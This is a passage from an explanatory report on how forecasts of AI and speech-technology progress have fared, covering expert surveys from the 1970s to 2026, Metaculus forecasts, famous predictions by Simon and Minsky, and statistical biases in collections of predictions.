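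No machine in 1990 came close to such a score. The translation forecast is harder to grade because Gordon and Helmer set no standard of quality. Georgetown's system began translating Russian for Euratom in 1963, so a lenient grader could say the event happened before the experts forecast it, while a strict one would put it in the 21st century. The Delphi method brings the experts' answers closer together, but people can still agree on a date while imagining very different machines.

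In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published an informal poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Hardly anyone expected one within ten years. The rest split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the median answer was 50 years, or about 2023. Michie didn't specify a test, so nobody can say for certain whether the machines of 2023 met his description.

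Oscar Firschein and three colleagues polled AI specialists in the same year, but asked about specific products. Products are easier to recognise when they arrive, but their release dates depend on prices and customers as well as on what machines can do.

### Five surveys of speech researchers

The longest series about language began in 1997, at a workshop on automatic speech recognition. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, describes how he handed out a sheet with twelve statements about the future. He asked people to write down the year in which each would become true, or an X for "never". He repeated the survey every six years with the same twelve statements and some new ones. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, combine the results of all five surveys:

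| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Wait | "Never" | Revision rate since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 years | 17% | |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 years | 22% | 1.67 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 years | 28% | 1.33 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 years | 17% | -0.5 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 years | 2% | 0.83 |

In the surveys up to 2009, the predicted dates for the events moved back by more years than had passed between surveys, and more people answered "never" each time. Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future generally seemed no nearer than before.

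The predicted date moved earlier for the first time in 2015. In their 2016 report on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer suggested that the causes were Apple's launch of Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

Moore and Marxer call the 2021 result a dramatic increase in optimism. That fairly describes the "never" answers, which almost disappeared, but the median predicted date moved five years later over six years. Over the whole 24 years it moved 20 years later, which is the same rate, so the wait until that date shrank only from 13 years to nine. If the wait kept shrinking that slowly, it would take another 54 years to reach zero.

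In 1997 one respondent jokingly answered every statement with "in 10 years", and added that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for the next 25. The median forecast did stay close to 10 years for the statement that voice control would become as common in cars as power windows. It was 10, 9, 11, 10 and 9 years in the five surveys from 1997 to 2021.

Many of the statements concern what people will use, so slippage in the overall median doesn't always reflect slow progress in speech technology. In 1997 the median respondent expected that by 2007 people would normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone. In 2015 the median date was 2032, and 41% answered "never". Respondents explained that booking on the web was easier.

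The respondents were also right to doubt some popular forecasts about how people would use the technology. In 2003 Moore added six statements from Kurzweil's books to the survey, and the respondents dated four of them at least two decades later than Kurzweil had. One was that people would create most of their text by dictating it, which Kurzweil had expected by 2009.

The 1997 results were so negative that people at the workshop worried about the effect on funding agencies and agreed not to publish them. The results did not appear in print for eight years. This created a clear selection effect, because anyone who collected speech researchers' published forecasts in those years would have missed the views of 81 of them.

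### Ten minutes on the telephone

Two of the original twelve statements describe human-level performance. In one, somebody can talk on the phone with an automatic chat line for more than ten minutes without realising that it isn't human. In the other, speech recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber.

| Survey | Telephone conversation | "Never" | Transcription | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
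| 1997 | 2050 | 30% | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 2050 | 34% | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 2050 | 36% | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 2035 | 5% | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 2030 | 0% | 2030 | 0% |

The telephone forecast had a revision rate of zero for twelve years, probably in part because respondents favored round numbers. In each of the first four surveys, 2050 was an unusually popular answer, whichever statement they were asked about. The rate then dropped to -2.5 between 2009 and 2015, and was -0.83 between 2015 and 2021.

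The sudden fall in the median from 2050 to 2035 exaggerates how far people changed their dates. Moore and Marxer evidently rank "never" as later than any year, so the share of respondents who answer "never" can shift the median a long way. In 2003, 47% answered "never" to the statement about dictating most text. Those who named a year gave 2033 on average, but the median for all respondents was 2100.

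The median answer to the telephone statement fell from 2050 in 2009 to 2035 in 2015, but it could have fallen by many years even if nobody who expected the event had changed their date. The share answering "never" fell from 36% to 5%, either because sceptics changed their minds or because fewer of them took part. The median counts "never" as later than any year, so in 2009 about 78% of those who named a year had to name 2050 or earlier for the median to be 2050. In 2015, with few "never" answers, the median was close to the middle of the years that people named.

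The telephone test is easier than a Turing test in one respect, because the caller isn't looking for a machine. In 2018 Google played recordings of its assistant Duplex booking a haircut and a restaurant table, and the people who answered seemed not to notice anything odd. Those calls were short, and each covered a single subject. In the 2026 speech test, listeners could still identify most spoken dialogues with machines, but they knew some of the speakers were machines. An unsuspecting caller might well talk to a current system for ten minutes without realising, though nobody seems to have tested this under controlled conditions. If a machine does this before 2030, the dates from the first three surveys will have been more than 20 years too late.

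### Transcription after the parity claims

The median forecast date for human parity in transcription moved later by 1.67 years per calendar year, then later by 0.83, then earlier by 0.83, and then stayed at 2030. Microsoft announced in 2016 and 2017, between the last two surveys, that it had reached parity, but the median respondent in 2021 still expected parity to be nine years away.

The respondents must have known about such claims, since some of them had already pointed out in 2015 that companies claimed human-level performance on particular tasks. But the statement doesn't specify any recordings, and the respondents probably had a wider range of speech in mind than clear telephone calls.

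If clear telephone speech is enough, machines met the standard in 2016, and the 1997 survey's median forecast of 2020 was the most accurate of the five. Later respondents knew much more about the technology but gave less accurate dates. If machines must also cope with noisy rooms and overlapping voices, the forecast of 2030 may be right or too early.

The answers about dictation software suggest another possible explanation, which is that some respondents may not have checked what was already on sale. Respondents estimated when more than half of new PCs would have dictation on them, at purchase or shortly after. The median answer was 2015 in the 2009 survey and 2016 in the 2015 survey. But Microsoft built dictation into Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007 and came with most new PCs, so this had arguably happened by the time of the 2009 survey. Respondents may instead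 have meant dictation that worked well.

### Methods the respondents did not expect to lose

In 2003 Moore also asked when most speech recognisers would completely abandon n-grams, the statistics on short runs of words that they used to predict the next word. Of the respondents, 47% said never, and the median date was 2100. For hidden Markov models, the standard method for matching sounds to words, 41% said never. By 2015 only 9% said never for either method, and the median dates had moved to 2030 for n-grams and 2025 for hidden Markov models.

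The forecast dates for human-level performance kept moving later until 2009, then stopped. Part of the explanation is that respondents knew from their own work how slowly the existing methods were improving. Nearly half of them didn't believe that anything would replace those methods, so they had no reason to allow for faster progress. Longer experience didn't help them anticipate it, since optimism in 2009 had no correlation with how long a person had worked in the field.

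### Small samples and round numbers

The 2021 survey had only 21 respondents, although many people attended the workshop online. Each respondent gave almost 5% of the answers, and the 2% of answers that were "never" amount to about six out of 252. If the respondents had been a random sample of speech researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the median answer to a single statement would run from roughly the sixth-lowest answer to the sixteenth-lowest. For a distant event, those two answers could easily be decades apart.

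The 21 respondents were not a random sample. Of these, 62% gave their names, compared with 4% in 2003. Moore and Marxer take this as a sign that they answered carefully, but it may also mean that sceptics stayed away. If so, the fall in "never" answers partly reflects who took part. Participation was higher in 1997 and 2003, when a little under half of the people at the workshop returned their forms.

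Rounding affects the revision rates too. Four of the five overall medians end in a 0 or a 5. If everyone rounds to the nearest five years, each median can be off by two and a half years, and a rate over six years can be off by 5/6, or 0.83. The true rates for 2015 and 2021 could then have been much closer together than -0.5 and 0.83.

The choice of average matters even more. Moore's first report used means, which were 2056 in 1997 and 2055 in 2003, and concluded that the respondents had become neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic. Those means give a revision rate of -0.17, while the medians for the same two surveys give 1.67. A few extreme answers distorted the means, such as the year 4001 for the telephone conversation and the year 10,000 for the end of speech research. The median is the better choice here because such answers hardly affect it.

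### AI Impacts and the language milestones

Since 2016 Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the organisers contacted 1,634 authors and 352 answered. The organisers asked when 32 milestones, several of them about language, would become feasible, and put each one to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. They asked about the same milestones again in 2022, when 738 people took part.

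In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded the results. The dates and outcomes below come from Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the revision rates follow from them:

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Revision rate | Reached by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 0.9 | 2022 |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 0.2 | 2022 |
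| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 1 | 2022 |
| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 0.3 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | 0.7 | No |
| Transcribe speech in various accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 0.2 | Unclear |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | 0.8 | No |
| Write a novel that becomes a *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | -2.3 | No |

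The 2016 respondents did well. Of the 32 milestones, Alexander counted six that came later than the respondents' median date and six that came earlier. Their median date for the history essay was exactly right, though few people outside the field would have guessed it at the time.

Nine milestones arrived earlier than respondents to the 2022 survey expected, and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range they had thought 90% likely. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They also expected that no program would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but Alexander credits a 2019 program with reaching that milestone.

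No system had publicly met the milestones that ChatGPT met before the survey, so respondents can't have been confused by being asked about something that had already happened, as they may have been with the poker question. The error is worse under AI Impacts' definition of "feasible", which is that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, everything ChatGPT could do in November 2022 was already feasible when the respondents answered that summer.

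Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a problem of a given difficulty, and choose the same wait whatever the year. They would have put a moderately hard task five to ten years away in 2016 and again in 2022. If the task arrives in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks good and the 2022 forecast looks bad, although both groups reasoned in the same way. The median slip across the milestones was three years in six, halfway between keeping the original date and keeping the original wait. His explanation seems better than a loss of expertise, and it means that the 2016 group's good record was partly luck.

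Alexander's grades are open to dispute. He dates the transcription milestone to 2022 in one table but lists it as not yet reached in another. The translation milestone covers most kinds of text and most widely spoken languages, so Microsoft's 2018 result for Chinese news would not have met it. But GPT-4 had been out for three months when Alexander graded the translation milestone as not met, and another judge might have graded it as met.

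Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The predicted dates were earlier than in the previous survey for 21 of 32 milestones and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. For 15 of the 18 tasks compared with the 2016 survey, the predicted date was still later than the 2016 respondents had given.

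### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asks about human-level general intelligence, which it defines in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

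The organisers ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports its dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They are the years in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
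| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and to think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about the hardest job may have led them to give later dates.

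The gap also makes the revision rates less reliable. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier, a rate of -0.17 years per year, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later, a rate of 4.7. Opinion would have seemed stable from the tasks alone, while the occupations alone would have suggested that researchers had lost confidence. Both dates have moved earlier since then, with the date for all tasks falling by about ten years per year up to October 2023 and about four years per year after that.

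Smaller changes of wording also affect the answers. The organisers asked half the respondents in which year the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance after set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023 the first group's 50% date for every task was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, so it depends partly on how the question was asked.

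The organisers also had to choose how to combine the answers. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If three researchers were certain of 2030, 2060 and 2150 respectively, averaging their probabilities would give a 50% date of 2060, but averaging their dates would give 2080. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the surveys to find out how much such choices matter. When he pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range describes the respondents' uncertainty better than a single year would.

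### Whether opinions changed or respondents did

The people who answered the AI Impacts surveys were mostly different each time. Only about 45 of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the average forecast can change even if no individual's forecast does. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than those with first degrees from North America, so a different mix of the two groups would shift the average forecast.

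*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a panel from the 2016 survey answered again in late 2019, and that its forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. This is a revision rate of 4.7, but the panel was small and the change was not statistically significant. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060 for machines that can do every or almost every human task. On this evidence, researchers had not become more optimistic in the three years before GPT-3, and may have become less so.

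It is unclear whether the choice of respondents makes the forecast dates too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports the opposite concern about the 2024 survey. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster progress, were probably under-represented because they publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. Only about 10% of the people invited to that survey replied. Grace and colleagues checked for bias from non-response in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but this check could not detect bias from leaving out researchers who had stopped publishing.

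The change in 2023 was probably real, because it was too large to be a sampling accident, it came after ChatGPT, and respondents from the four newly added publication venues held much the same views as those from the original two. But the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years, while the dates for individual milestones moved one year on average. ChatGPT seems to have changed respondents' general impression of the field much more than their view of any particular task.

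### Expert dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional at every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

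The condition makes 2050 sound earlier than it is. An even chance by 2050, if AGI arrives this century, combined with an 80% chance that it does, comes to about

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

The ordinary even-odds date, which is what AI Impacts reports, would therefore be later than 2050.

Asking what other panelists will agree on is also different from asking what will happen. The institute confused the two in an earlier report. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if the panel always splits 23 to 77, the chance that a majority sees rapid progress is zero. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the correction, which followed a complaint from titotal, the blogger who had criticised *AI 2027*.

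A poll in October 2026 gave much earlier dates. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it to take three to five. The median answer falls between 2029 and 2031, about two decades earlier than the institute's experts predicted.

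Cybernews's sample is small and may not be typical, but much of the difference probably comes from replacing "every occupation" with "a wide range" of tasks. A model that writes, translates and programs well can do a wide range of tasks and still fail at hundreds of office jobs. Even with the easier definition, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

### Metaculus and the date that stopped getting closer

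Metaculus lets people change their forecasts at any time, so its record is more detailed than that of any survey. One of its most popular questions asks when somebody will publicly demonstrate the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, as in the sentence about the jug and the cupboard
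- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn to explore every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

According to Alexander, the forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It dropped steeply in April 2022, when Google described its language model PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it, perhaps because forecasters were already convinced by PaLM's results that larger models would keep improving.

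By early 2024 the forecast date was around 2026. On 26 July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The date had moved about one year later for each year that passed, so the event stayed about two years away. During the same years, machines passed the three-player Turing test and kept up the performance for 15 minutes.

The forecast could move later because the question requires much more than language. A single system must meet every requirement, including finishing *Montezuma's Revenge*, and better language skills don't bring a model closer to doing that. Somebody also has to run all the tests on one system and publish the results, which companies gain little from doing, and the Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019. One of the best forecasters on the site commented in 2022 that he was less worried about whether an AI could pass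 the tests than about whether anyone would run them.

Part of the slippage may arise only because the event has not happened yet. If a forecaster in January 2024 thought the event equally likely at any time in the next ten years, her even-odds date would have been January 2029. By January 2026, with the event still not having happened, that date would have moved to January 2030, a revision rate of 0.5.

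## How accurate published predictions have been

The best-known predictions of human-level AI came from people who volunteered a date in a speech, book or magazine, rather than in response to a survey. Critics have quoted a few of these predictions for decades as proof that the field always overpromises. Most of the quotations are genuine, though often shortened, but one of the most popular is probably not.

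### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, said in a 1957 talk that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon wrote the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage.

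Simon gave a deadline of ten years for four narrower events, which was more specific than "a visible future". *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) lists them: a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, the prediction came true 29 years late.

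Simon (1960) made his more famous forecast in *The New Science of Management Decision*, a short book for managers. He wrote that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man ...", which set a deadline of 1980. He reprinted the text in 1965, and some people, including American Heritage (2001), count from the reprint and put the deadline at 1985. The forecast missed both dates by decades, since no machine can do every kind of human work even in 2026.

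Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as work in rough surroundings or face to face with customers. But people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still pay him to type because her time is worth more in court. Simon made this distinction himself by starting the sentence about machines with "technologically" and the one about jobs with "economically". The context shows that he was not predicting mass unemployment, but his forecast of what machines could do was still wrong.

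### Minsky's generation and the quotation he denied

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made his best-known prediction in a 1967 textbook, *Computation*. "Within a generation," he was convinced, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". *American Heritage* quotes this sentence without the claim about compartments of intellect, which is easier to check than the claim that the problem will be substantially solved.

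If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's prediction should have come true between 1992 and 1997. Even allowing for the qualifiers "few" and "substantially", it failed, because programs of the mid-1990s could not keep up an ordinary conversation. Minsky had become less optimistic by 1982, when he called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Minsky had been more careful in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016 without seeing this happen. But nobody can mark the prediction wrong, because "may" gives no particular probability.

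A 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach quotes Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years (1973 to 1978), but the quotation is disputed and best avoided. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called it made up in the 1990s. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, although Raphael said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

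Minsky may still have said what *Life* quoted. He later recalled that his real view had matched John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no version of that joke from before 1977. What Minsky expected in 1970 is uncertain, and a fair record of his forecasts should leave out the *Life* quotation.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, is a better example of early optimism because he revised his own date in print. In 1962 he guessed that machines would overtake people and set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. If the two events are the same, his predicted date moved 16 years later in 8 years, a revision rate of 2. No such machine had appeared by 2004, the end of his range.

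### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people tend to remember the ones that failed spectacularly. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

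Few of the 95 named a single year with a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date by fixed rules:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the middle.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction summarised a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

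These rules require some guesswork. "Within forty years" becomes a prediction of 20 years if it is read as a range, but 40 if it is read as an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the same problem with "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", which could be recorded as predictions 50 years apart although the speakers probably meant much the same.

Predictions most often put AI 16 to 25 years away. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Armstrong and Sotala mention a popular explanation that people who predict AI in about 20 years seem to be working on something important but will have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. The data are compatible with this explanation but can't show why people chose those dates. Some of the clustering may also come from converting longer date ranges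 to their midpoints.

A misreading of the spreadsheet made the two groups look so alike that Armstrong and Sotala concluded experts had nothing to add. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had a column for how the person had arrived at the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant an appeal to expert intuition instead of a model or an argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that he had coded the data this way and that it was then misunderstood.

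So the "non-experts" included the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, and the "experts" included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. When Grace's project AI Impacts sorted the predictors by what they worked on, the groups no longer looked alike. The percentages below are Armstrong's own recount, and the median dates are AI Impacts' figures for predictions made since 2000:

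| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The last two medians are based on only six predictions each. The 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher is harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show which group knew more.

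AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and by adding some missing predictions, which left 65. The median date by Armstrong's method stayed at 2030 and predictors still disagreed by decades, but the claim about experts no longer held up. Neither analysis supported the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala had found only 12 of 55 predictions within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts found practically no correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait.

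### Predictions that nobody can score yet

Armstrong and Sotala could count only 15 of the 95 predictions as failures, because the dates given in the others had not yet arrived. They found that the time between making a prediction and the date it gave varied in much the same way among these 15 as in the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions probably contained the same errors.

Scoring only the predictions that have come due makes forecasters look more optimistic than they are, because a date that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. Suppose 100 people each name a different year from 2001 to 2100, and it arrives in 2050. The group is well balanced, since 49 people chose too early a year and 50 too late. But at the end of 2026, only 26 of the dates have passed, all of them too early, so a critic who scored those would find a failure rate of 100%.

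The failures also tend to be the short predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with an invented case. Say that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predict AI in ten years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. At the end of 2010 the count would be:

| Predicted wait | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 0 |
| 20 years | 20 | 10 |
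| 30 years | 10 | 20 |

The failed predictions have an average wait of about 17 years and the open ones about 27, even though people's habits never changed. Armstrong and Sotala reported that failed predictions look just like the whole collection. The likely explanation is that later forecasters chose somewhat different waits from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. The problem remains in 2026, because the median predicted date is 2030 and at least half of the predictions in the collection are still open.

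### Who publishes a prediction

A collection of predictions can also mislead because some people never publish their views. In a field of 100 researchers, for example, half might expect AI in 20 years and half in 60. If 40% of the optimists publish a prediction but only 10% of the sceptics do, readers will find 20 optimistic predictions and five sceptical ones. The published predictions then average 28 years, while the average across the whole field is 40.

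There are good reasons to expect published predictions to be biased toward shorter timelines. Someone who thinks AI is ten years off has urgent news, and so has more reason to write a book about it than someone who thinks it is a century off. People who collect predictions can add to this bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that the original collection recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's.

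AI Impacts estimated the size of the effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave later dates, typically by less than a decade and at most by about two. The comparison is rough, and it can't detect a bias that affects both the statements and the surveys. For example, optimists may be more likely to become AI researchers, and so be overrepresented in both. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this effect makes AGI researchers' predictions up to two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, but acknowledges that the AGI researchers may instead know something the others don't.

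The searchers' own contacts also shaped the collection. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky, a member of that circle, had co-founded the institute that paid for the search. The collection has only three individual predictions from the years between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. Many researchers had become wary of promising human-level AI by then, and any who stopped making predictions are missing from the collection for those years.

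### "Always twenty years away"

The joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away also has a 20-year version. The 20-year version implies that most people predict human-level AI in about 20 years and that the predicted wait never gets shorter.

The tendency to predict that human-level AI is about 20 years away has been exaggerated. In the 2012 study, predictions of 16 to 25 years were the most common, but they made up only 34 of the 95, or 36%. The median prediction in AI Impacts' version of the data was 30 years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reports weak evidence of a tendency to say 20 years, and little evidence that it comes from a bias.

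The claim about the wait held up better for a time. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and its wait was only 0.13. However, most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, which is too short a period to test a claim about what is "always" true. The six predictions from before 1980 all had waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The six people who made them were not typical of their time, though, since Michie's 1973 poll had a median of 50 years.

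Since then, the predicted wait has shrunk. In the AI Impacts surveys, it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024 for machines that can do every task. The joke described the published predictions of the 1990s and 2000s fairly well, but it fits those of the 2020s poorly.

### What sceptics said machines could not do

Scoring forecasts by their dates favours sceptics. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2000 or by 2020, so everyone who said it wouldn't was right, however poor their reasons were. It is fairer to judge sceptics by their claims about particular abilities.

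Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, wrote the most famous attack on early AI for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He called machine translation the field's "most unequivocal failure" and argued that people rely on three abilities that programs lacked: being aware of things at the edge of their attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that two of them, which included chess and everyday language, depend on these abilities. He wrote that significant progress on those two types "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

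Taken literally, Dreyfus's claim was wrong. A chess program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967, a digital computer beat the world champion in 1997, and digital computers now run GPT-5 and LLaMA. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, had already attacked this part of the argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he found nothing but muddle in the explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess.

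Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus much more favorably. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus usually meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and that his criticisms of those methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The history of machine translation and of Cyc supports those criticisms, since programmers never managed to write enough rules to deal with ambiguity. Dreyfus deserves credit for predicting that the programs would fail, though not for attributing the failure to the computers themselves.

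The Dartmouth workshop organisers' prediction turned out much worse than Dreyfus's, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that this would have been hard to know at the time. In 1955 the organisers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. By most reasonable standards their prediction looked more reliable, because they were leading experts with a concrete plan and Dreyfus was an outsider who was rude about the field.

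Shannon soon became more cautious. In 1961 he said that translation might require a new type of computer in which only groups of components, not single ones, do jobs that anyone can easily describe. Neural networks work rather like this, although they run on ordinary chips. He gave no date, but he described what was missing better than Dreyfus did.

John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired the ALPAC committee, argued in 1969 that a machine could not transcribe ordinary speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. In 2016, a system with nothing like that intelligence matched professional transcribers on telephone calls. Pierce was right that a machine would need more than sound, since the system also used a great deal of information about which words go together, but he overestimated how much more it would need.

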